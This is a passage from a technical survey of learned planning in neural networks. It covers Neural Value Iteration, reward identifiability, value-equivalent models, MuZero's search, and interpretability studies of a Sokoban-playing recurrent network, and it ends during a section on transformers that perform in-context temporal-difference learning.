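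Conventional solvers store α as a table, which fails when there are too many states. In the test problem RockSample, a robot on a 20 × 20 grid must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that is less reliable at longer range. With 20 rocks there are 400 × 2^20, or about 419 million, states. One table would take 1.7 GB at four bytes per entry, while a network that approximates it takes less than 20 MB.

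Each Bellman update finds the best new plan for one belief. A simulator then starts the plan from sampled states, and a new small network learns to predict the plan's value. The training target is the immediate reward plus the discounted output of the network for whichever plan comes next. When planning ends, the robot can discard the networks because it needs only the plans' actions and the links between them.

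A VIN unrolls Bellman updates as layers, passes gradients back through all of them, and learns the rewards and transitions. Neural Value Iteration also uses Bellman updates, but performs them outside the networks. No gradient passes from one update to the previous one, so memory for backpropagation does not grow with planning depth. The simulator supplies the rewards and transitions, and the result solves a single problem instead of a family of maps. Approximation errors can still pass from one network to the next. If each network is within ε of its target, the combined error can approach ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument as in ordinary value iteration.

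On the largest RockSample problem, the method scored 12.3 within 24 hours. A solver that estimates α by repeated simulation scored 4.6, and a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning scored 4.0. On a version with 12,544 states, SARSOP, a conventional solver that stores the tables, did better than the method, scoring 21.6 to its 19.0. The method can handle continuous states, but it still needs a limited set of actions and observations. For a robot with a continuous range of movements, You and colleagues limited the choice to nine movements.

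## Does a learned planner need a true model of the world?

Neural Value Iteration plans with a simulator that supplies the correct rewards and transitions. A VIN's latent MDP need not match the real task, because a VIN trained on an expert's actions is scored only on the actions its plan produces.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose we give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is 0 in states where the run ends. We then change the reward for each move from s to s′:

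R_new(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To find the new optimal values, we can try V∗(s) − Φ(s) in the Bellman equation. The value of action a becomes

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V∗(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) − Φ(s)

The γΦ(s′) terms cancel, which leaves the old action value minus Φ(s). Every action value in s changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same, and the largest value is V∗(s) − Φ(s), as assumed. If the outcome of a move is uncertain, the terms also cancel for each possible s′.

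The table shows two potentials for the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9. One equals the optimal value of each cell, and the other is 5 at cell 2 and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward for moving | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, Φ = V∗ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, Φ = V∗ | −0.073 | −0.154 | −0.171 | −0.190 |
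| Right, Φ = 5 in cell 2 | 4.5 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, Φ = 5 in cell 2 | 0 | −5 | 4.5 | 0 |

With Φ = V∗, reaching the goal gives no reward, and the only non-zero rewards are penalties for going the wrong way. A single Bellman update then finds the best action in every cell, because the rewards already contain the result of planning. With the other potential, entering cell 2 adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the detour gains nothing. Going right is best in every cell under all three reward functions.

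*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that guiding a learning agent with extra rewards preserves the optimal policy in any MDP if those rewards are potential-based. Each extra reward must equal the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, where potential is a number assigned to each state. Without further knowledge of the MDP, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can lead the agent to a worse policy.

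In a single known MDP, far more reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them. We can choose any number as the value of each state, set the rewards of the best actions to match, and give every other action any reward low enough to keep it worse. In the corridor, a reward of 0 for "right" and −1 for "left" in every cell works, although it has nothing to do with the goal. If someone later reversed the controls, an agent planning with these rewards would keep choosing "right" and never reach cell 5.

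An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the expert follows a softmax policy with a known temperature and moves have deterministic outcomes, the policy determines the rewards of all possible moves up to potential-based shaping. The corridor has eight rewards, two for each of its four cells. The policy gives one independent probability per cell, so four numbers, the potentials of the cells, remain undetermined. If the temperature is also unknown, so is the scale of the rewards.

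### What a sensible reward map shows

The expert's actions determine neither the scale nor the sign of a VIN's reward map. The map that Tamar and colleagues obtained was negative at obstacles and positive at the goal. If we multiply both the map and the reward kernels by −1, obstacles become positive and the goal becomes negative, but the products of map and kernels stay the same, and so does every action value.

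The kernels can also include a shaping term. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −2 times the reward map, this term leaves the map itself unchanged but changes the weight on the cell the agent enters from 1 to −0.8 and the weight on the cell it leaves from 0 to 2. The agent then receives a penalty for entering the goal, but a larger reward for leaving makes up for it. After enough updates, the plan is the same as before.

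Two features of the VIN limit which rewards it can learn. First, the same small network has to produce the rewards for thousands of training maps, which rules out rewards that work on only one of them. Skalse and colleagues also expect data from several MDPs to reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Second, the reward network has two three-by-three layers, so each reward depends on only a five-by-five patch of the map. It therefore can't contain the distance to a goal 20 cells away, as the rewards with Φ = V∗ do, and the planning layers have to carry that information. A deeper reward network could do part of the planning.

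A plausible reward map is therefore reasonable evidence that the network distinguishes obstacles from open cells, but not that the map's values are the true rewards. A more direct test would be to erase a wall from the map and see whether the plan goes through the gap. CALVIN's model is less ambiguous because extra losses train parts of it to match the expert's observed movements.

### Value equivalence

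If a planner can do without a true model, which errors are harmless? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer. Let T_π v be the result of one Bellman update of a function v under a fixed policy π:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Let T̃_π be the same update with the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

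T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

For example, suppose the corridor has a lamp that comes on or goes off at random after each move. A full description of the state must include the lamp, which doubles the number of states. Now take a model in which the lamp is always off. If cell 4 is worth 1 whether or not the lamp is on, going right from cell 3 is worth

0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 in the real corridor

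0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the model

The two agree for every cell and action as long as the values do not depend on the lamp. The updated values don't depend on it either, so value iteration gives the same result in both after any number of updates. But suppose we also require agreement for a function that gives cell 4 the value 1.2 with the lamp on and 0.8 with it off. The real update still gives 0.9, but the model gives 0.72, so the model is no longer acceptable.

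Each additional function therefore shrinks the set of acceptable models. The corridor without the lamp has five cells and two actions, so its transition table has ten rows of five probabilities. If the rewards are known, each function adds one linear equation per row. Two policies, "always left" and "always right", are enough to test every row, and every other policy is a mixture of these two, cell by cell. For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the acceptable transition tables form a set of dimension at most

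|S| × (|S| × |A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With both policies, the bound is 30 for two functions, 10 for four and 0 for five, at which point only the true table remains. With one policy and five functions it is still 25, because nothing tests the other action.

A planner rarely needs every possible function, and a small model does better when it doesn't have to fit them all. Grimm and colleagues used data from random actions to train models of limited capacity, some for value equivalence and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible. On two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was low. This supports training the model through the planning computation, as a VIN does.

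### What "proper" value equivalence changes

It is hard to know in advance which functions will come up during planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing only the final values. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment, even if the intermediate updates differ.

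Suppose that in an inaccurate model of the corridor, every move right leads straight to the goal, with a reward of 0.729 from cell 1, 0.81 from cell 2, 0.9 from cell 3 and 1 from cell 4. This model gives the correct values for the policy of always going right. However, a single update starting from zero gives cell 1 a value of 0.729, while the true model gives 0.

Under this definition, several models can be acceptable even when a model has to match the value of every policy. In one experiment on a grid of four rooms, such a model included diagonal moves that the real environment did not allow. Its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value.

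Planning with a false model can still produce a policy that is optimal in reality. Let π̃ be the best deterministic policy in the model and π∗ the best one in reality. In the model, π̃ is worth at least as much as π∗. If the model gives both policies their true values, the same holds in reality, so π̃ is optimal there too.

The guarantee requires the model to match every deterministic policy. In the model with the jumps, nothing fixes the result of going left. If the model assigns that move a reward of 5, the planner will choose it. Leaving out even one policy can cause a failure if it is the only optimal one. The corridor has 16 deterministic policies, but a 16 × 16 map with eight moves has 8^256, so no training procedure can test each one.

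### Planning without updating every state

Like XLVIN, several earlier networks apply a learned model repeatedly from the current state instead of updating every state. They use the Bellman equation to combine the predicted rewards and values.

The predictron, which Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, designed for prediction rather than control, has no actions. From an internal state, its model produces the next internal state, a reward r, a discount γ and a value v. After k steps, its estimate is

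g_k = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂(… + γₖ₋₁(rₖ + γₖvₖ)…))

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, expanded k times. A second version combines the estimates for all depths, with learned weights that can stop the calculation early.

Training adjusts the whole network until its estimates match the observed outcomes, so an internal step need not correspond to a step in the real world. On 13 × 13 mazes, the network learned to predict almost perfectly which cells a simple fixed policy would visit. Although the training data showed only complete routes, the network's prediction grew outwards from the starting cell, often by several moves per internal step. On larger mazes and a simulated pool table, versions with learned rewards and discounts predicted much better than versions without them.

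Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, added a choice of actions. Their network also predicts rewards, discounts and values from an internal state, but the next internal state depends on the action. The value of a state at depth d mixes a direct estimate with the result of looking further ahead:

V^d(s) = (1/d) V(s) + ((d − 1)/d) max over a of Q^(d−1)(s, a)

Q^d(s, a) = r + γV^d(s′)

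At depth 1, V^1(s) is the direct estimate V(s). If the direct estimate is 5 and the best action one level down is worth 7, the value at depth 2 is their average, 6. Averaging reduces the effect of an error at any single depth. To save computation, the network follows only the four best actions at each of the first three levels and a single action after that. It beat a standard Q-learning network on several Atari games, and in a navigation task with random events it was more robust than a planner that predicted future observations.

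TreeQN evaluates all sequences of actions up to a fixed depth, then takes a maximum over actions at each level as it passes values back up the tree. It is closely related to ATreeC, the agent that Deac and colleagues compared with XLVIN. Grimm and colleagues (2020) interpret all these designs, along with the VIN, as approximate ways to learn a value-equivalent model.

### How MuZero plans

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) combines a learned model with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of actions more deeply than others. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using the exact rules of the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without being given those rules for its search, and it set records on Atari games.

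*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three learned functions. An encoder turns the current observation into an internal state z. A dynamics function takes z and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A prediction function takes z and gives a value and a policy prior (a probability for each action).

Each simulation in the search starts from the current state and repeatedly picks the action with the highest score

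Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(total visits to z) / (1 + visits to a)

where π is the policy prior and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried action A eight times and B twice. A has an average value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.8, and B has an average value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.2. The scores are 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 for A and 0.6 + 0.26 = 0.86 for B, so the next simulation tries B.

When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state, the dynamics function adds a new state to the tree, and the prediction function estimates its value. The search then works back to the root, and at each step it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value from below and updates the average for that action. Value iteration takes a maximum here, whereas MuZero's average approaches the maximum only as more simulations choose the best action.

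After the search, MuZero picks a real action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. The visit counts also serve as the training target for the policy prior, so later searches start from a better guess. The target for the value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ v_search

The rewards come from n real steps, and v_search is the search's value estimate for the state reached after them. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. Any error in v_search is multiplied by γⁿ in the target, just as n Bellman updates would shrink it.

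MuZero trains its dynamics function by applying it to the actions the agent took and comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. The loss never compares a predicted internal state with the real next state. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified form of this loss, under a mild assumption, gives an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence for only the policy that collects the data. A bound for one policy is much weaker than the condition for safe planning. When they added a loss for the values of earlier policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

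### How good is MuZero's model?

He and colleagues tested whether the model also works for other policies. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three deterministic tasks: pole balancing, spacecraft landing and the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate a few steps ahead, but errors grew with every further step. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agent learned later, clearly in two of the tasks and less clearly in Breakout. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

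He and colleagues tested how well the search could plan with the learned model alone. They removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned values with random continuations inside the model. The search still worked to some extent in pole balancing, though much less well than with the true model, but it failed completely in landing and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning improved on the prior's own choices in pole balancing and landing, but not in Breakout. The prior speeds up the search and keeps it among the actions for which the model is accurate.

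Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much the search contributes at each stage. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. In the table, 0 is an untrained network's score and 100 is full MuZero's. Without the full search, the training targets came from looking one step ahead and the actions came from the policy prior.

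| Full search provides training targets | Full search chooses actions in training | Full search chooses actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. At test time, the trained policy prior did almost as well without search, except in Go and in swinging up a jointed arm, where search helped a great deal. Deep search was rarely necessary. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

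More search after training could lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of the normal setting. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised scores by only about 2 points over the normal setting, so the model's errors were not the main limit on most of these tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues used breadth-first search, which tries all actions regardless of the prior, performance collapsed even with the true simulator, probably because the learned value estimates were poor for states the agent rarely visited.

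The same weakness appeared on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Planning with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. Planning with the true simulator helped more, but agents still scored well below what they would have scored if trained on the new mazes. A true model is therefore not enough for good planning if the search also relies on values learned elsewhere.

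### Learned values in robot planning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with influencing later work on random environments, complex actions and learning from stored data. Two systems from 2026 apply learned values to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Both build on vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

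Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *World-Value-Action Model* that most random sequences of movements are physically impossible or useless. If each movement had a one in ten chance of spoiling the sequence, only 0.5% of 50-movement sequences would be usable. Their system therefore searches over the random inputs of a network that generates videos of possible futures. A second network estimates each future's discounted reward. The system shifts the distribution of inputs towards those that produce high-value futures, repeats this several times, and then converts the result into movements.

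Li and colleagues prove that this search's advantage over random movements in finding usable sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. However, the proof assumes that the video network already produces usable futures most of the time, which is the hard part. Li and colleagues also report higher success rates than earlier systems in simulation and on real robots. Unlike MuZero, the system must predict what the cameras will see, and its value network learns from complete discounted totals without Bellman updates.

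*V-VLAPS*, by Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), keeps a true simulator and learns only the values. A small network takes the internal features of a fixed robot model as input and predicts the discounted chance of success. Tree search adds this prediction to a score much like MuZero's. On five sets of simulated tasks, even without the learned values, search succeeded about 27 percentage points more often than the robot model alone.

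With ten minutes of search per run, the versions with and without learned values both succeeded 87.4% of the time. With 30 minutes, the version with learned values succeeded 91.6% of the time and the other 88.4%. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the 500 runs of each version as independent. Ren and colleagues explain that the predicted values hardly differ between options when the robot is far from finishing, so they help only once the search gets deep enough.

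Search at decision time helped far more here than in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. A likely reason is that the robot model had only imitated demonstrations, whereas MuZero's policy prior had learned from the results of many searches.

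## Do networks without a built-in planner learn to plan in a similar way?

Most of the networks described so far have a built-in planning procedure, such as value iteration or tree search. Training can also produce planning in a network that has no such procedure. The best-understood example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have read its plans from its internal numbers and worked out much of how it builds them.

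### A network trained to push boxes

In Sokoban, an agent on a grid has to push every box onto a target square. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The training was model-free, meaning the network received no rules and did not have to predict the next state. It learned only from rewards: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

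The design is called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Like the gated path planning network, it keeps a gated memory for each square and updates it with small convolution kernels. The main version has three layers with different weights and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The network also passes averages and maxima over the whole board to every square, which lets some information travel faster than it could through the kernels alone. A final general-purpose network turns the result into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

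The table shows the percentage of new Sokoban levels that each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| Residual network | 14 | 96 |
| Convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

The two networks with built-in planners did worst. The VIN probably struggled because its latent MDP has one state per square, whereas a Sokoban state must include the position of every box. Without walls, four boxes and an agent can be arranged on 64 squares in about 38 million ways. On a 32 × 32 navigation task, where squares do correspond to states, the VIN learned faster at first. After a million steps, it solved 80% of maps and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99% and the VIN 97%.

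### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged whether a network plans by three kinds of behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making better decisions when given more time. They did not require it to contain an explicit model or search. To test the effect of time, they showed the network the first image of a level for several steps without carrying out the moves it chose.

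In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC in nearly the same way. Six of these thinking steps, which add 54 layers of computation, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

Seeing the same image again would help a network that improves its plan with each pass, just as more updates help value iteration, but it would not help a network that had only learned which move suits which image. Two details also fit the planning explanation. Thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box can block the rest, they stopped the network from pushing that box about four steps too early.

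This evidence is indirect, however, because the network's memory is empty at the start of a level, and a delay would help any computation that needs several steps to fill that memory. The gain also did not correlate with the number of positions A* has to examine, so the network probably does not search the way A* does.

The trained network also gains time on its own by walking in circles before an irreversible push. Its internal plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

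### Reading the plan

Researchers look for a plan inside the network using probes, which are simple formulas, usually weighted sums, trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent or a box will next leave each square. Together, the predictions form a map of the planned routes. The routes appeared to grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and changing the internal numbers could steer the agent onto another route.

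Such interventions are necessary because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues applied them to difficult levels. Let h be the list of internal numbers at a square and p the probe's weights for one direction, so that the probe's score is p·h. The smallest change that raises the score to at least a chosen level α is

h_new = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / (p·p)

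They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Many attempts failed because the chosen push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 20.7% of cases by the same measure, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of box movements. The box probe also predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

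### Channels that store future moves

A probe combines many internal numbers and doesn't show how the network computes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that the plan is visible without a probe. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and many each stand for one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, the network plans to push a box right from that square.

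They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done, then moves to a short-term channel. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

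To test this classification, the researchers erased the stored values of a group of channels at every step and let the network recompute them from the current image. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. Group size therefore explains only part of the difference.

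The researchers also changed the values of individual channels in 10,000 recorded situations to try to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. It succeeded in about 99% of cases for the channels that hold the next action, but these channels are so close to the output that the result is weak evidence of planning.

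### How the paths grow and retreat

Kernels that read the image start short path segments next to boxes, the agent and targets. Other kernels then extend the segments. After a push to the right, the box is one square further right, so one kernel copies activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. Kernels that pass activity from one direction's channel to another's let the path turn. They are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

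The table shows an idealized "box right" channel in a row of seven squares, with a box in square 1 and a target in square 7.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Square 6 is active at the start because a push from there puts the box on the target. The two segments meet after two extensions, whereas value iteration needs six updates to carry the target's value back to square 1.

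Negative values stop a path at targets, boxes and walls. The same extension kernels carry these values back along a path that has hit an obstacle. In one 20 × 20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall and weakened this branch, and a different branch grew from the junction until it met the path coming from the box.

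When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it. They repeated this intervention at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, probably because negative values there also have other functions.

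One of these functions is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and soon only the strongest is active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and one disappeared within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

### Comparison with value iteration

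| | Value iteration on a grid | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each square | A value, computed from one action value per direction | Activity for each direction, in several channels |
| Spread | One square per update | One square per layer, apart from the board-wide averages and maxima |
| Starting points | Rewards, such as a goal | Targets, boxes and the agent |
| Walls | No value passes through | Negative activity, which also erases paths leading to the wall |
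| Choice of direction | Maximum | Stronger directions suppress weaker ones |
| Preference for short routes | Discounting or a cost per step | The first route to connect usually wins |
| Final result | The same from any starting values | Can depend on the starting values |

The local spread is weak evidence that the network learned something like value iteration, because its designers chose small kernels that are the same at every square. But the design did not require a separate channel for each direction or kernels that shift activity by exactly one move. These emerged during training, and they function much like the transition kernels of a VIN. Paths also grow backward from the targets, as values do in value iteration.

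The deepest difference from value iteration is that the network's final plan can depend on what its memory holds at the start. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested this with two routes to the same target, 7 and 13 squares long. They set the network's memory so that it already contained both routes except for their last two squares, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Value iteration would choose the shorter route in both cases, because each update shrinks the influence of the starting values. Since the network reached two different plans on the same map, its updates cannot be a contraction with a single solution. Nobody has shown that its activity settles at a solution of any Bellman equation.

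In large levels, the activity fades as paths get longer, much as values do in a VIN whose kernel weights add up to less than 1. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying the kernels that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 squares wide, but larger factors could make the activity chaotic. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first, so it has no need to learn a preference for short routes, and the fading is not one.

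Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the path activity to action values because it rises towards targets, falls at obstacles and determines which move the network makes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal optimisation. Whether the term fits depends on how strictly it is defined. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. The later work found competing pieces of paths, but no separate estimate of each complete plan's value.

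Four networks trained from other random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. The suppression between directions appeared within the first 1% of training. But the explanation does not cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. Networks with other designs, or trained on other games, may learn different methods.

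### Repeating a transformer block until the action settles

The DRC always runs nine layers per move. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, let the amount of computation vary. Their network applies one small transformer block again and again to an internal state and turns each result into action probabilities. It stops when two successive sets of probabilities, p and q, are nearly the same:

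Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ) < 0.001

If the probabilities of two actions change from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is 0.006 and the network continues. If they change only to 0.71 and 0.29, the sum is 0.0002 and the network stops. In training, the network ran at least 2 and at most 16 loops.

This rule would work badly for value iteration on a grid. If the agent is far from the goal, its action values don't change until the goal's value reaches it, so the rule would stop the updates long before then. A transformer can connect distant squares in a single loop, so it is less likely to stop too early.

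Rusch and colleagues trained each network for 100 million steps on the Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues had released. With 0.5 million weights, Looped Actor solved about twice as many levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many weights. Repeating the same weights therefore helped more than adding separate blocks, as it did in the VIN experiments that compared shared and separate weights. A version of Looped Actor that applied its block only once learned almost nothing. On 20 robot manipulation tasks, which need less planning, Looped Actor and the larger transformer had similar average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5%.

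Looped Actor also did better than a DRC, but the researchers had removed the DRC's memory between moves so that both networks had to plan from the current board alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original DRC, whose plans persist and improve from move to move.

In the levels it solved, Looped Actor used about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 pushes remained. In the levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to difficulty. A version that always ran 16 loops solved about as many levels, but versions with 4 or 8 loops did much worse. Stopping early made the network over 60% faster.

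Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution. Between the first and the sixteenth loop, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth, and from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. Picking a random push that hits nothing would be right 42% of the time for the next push. So the loops mostly improve the immediate decision, and the distant part of the plan stays imprecise. Without interventions like those on the DRC, these results don't show that the network uses the distant part, or that it builds plans backwards from the target.

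### When does adaptive computation pay off?

Rusch and colleagues also prove that a policy with a variable running time can need far less computation than any equally good policy with a fixed running time. In their example, a state is a bit b followed by a string x of n bits, and the agent chooses once between actions 0 and 1. If b is 0, the correct action is 0. If b is 1, x may contain the code of a computer program. In that case, the correct action is the opposite of the program's output when run on the same state for up to n² steps, or 0 if it gives no output in that time.

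Suppose a program always chooses correctly and takes the same number of steps on every state of length n. If n is large enough, one of these states contains the program's own code. If the program answered within n² steps on that state, the correct action would be the opposite of its answer, contradicting the assumption that it always chooses correctly. It must therefore take more than n² steps on that state, and hence on every other state of length n.

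A program with a variable running time can stop as soon as it has read a state with b = 0, which takes at most cn steps for some constant c. The states with b = 1 are so rare that they add at most one step to the average. The fixed program therefore needs at least n²/(cn + 1) times as much computation on average, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases.

The theorem describes a real advantage when most decisions are easy and a few are hard. But its hard states are artificial, and its decision problem ends after one action, so solving it requires no planning over time. Rusch and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a policy that uses computation efficiently.

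### Bellman updates on data in the input

The Sokoban networks learn one game. Some transformers can instead estimate values in an unfamiliar MDP from data in their input, without changing their weights. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a case in which the layers of a transformer carry out temporal-difference learning. This method estimates the value of states under a fixed policy by correcting the error

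e = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where R is the observed reward and s′ the next state.

The value estimate is V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features describing the state and w is a list of weights. Each observed transition i enters the transformer as a column containing the features φᵢ, the discounted next features γφᵢ′ and the reward Rᵢ. In the construction, attention changes only the last entry, which starts as the reward and which we can call eᵢ. The transformer is linear, meaning that it omits the softmax that attention normally applies. Each layer computes

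e_j ← e_j + Σ eᵢ [ φᵢ · (γφ_j′ − φ_j) ]

The sum runs over all transitions i. If w is the running total of the terms eᵢφᵢ, starting from zero, then e_j always equals R_j + γw·φ_j′ − w·φ_j, which is the temporal-difference error. Each layer therefore performs one round of learning. A separate column for the state of interest accumulates the negative of the value estimate, and the output reverses the sign.

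If the input lists every state once, with its one-hot feature (a 1 in the state's position and 0 elsewhere) and the average features of its next state, each layer performs exactly the Bellman update for a fixed policy. The table shows the result for the five-cell corridor when the policy always moves right and γ = 0.9.

| | Values of cells 1 to 4 | Errors of cells 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
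| After layer 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0, 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.81, 0, 0 |
| After layer 3 | 0, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.729, 0, 0, 0 |
| After layer 4 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Each layer adds the errors to the values, then passes them back one cell with a discount. The values match those of value iteration only because moving right is already the best policy here. The layers contain no maximum over actions, so they can evaluate a policy but cannot find a better one.

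*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar construction for transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice. The proof that the values converge requires each state to place most of its attention on data from that same state, more than 95% when γ = 0.9. The error then shrinks with every layer down to a floor that depends on the amount of data.

### Adding the choice of action

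Q-learning includes the missing maximum. In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) construct a transformer with two attention layers that performs a smoothed version of Q-learning. Its input contains the current weights w, a batch of n observed transitions, and the features of every action available in each next state.

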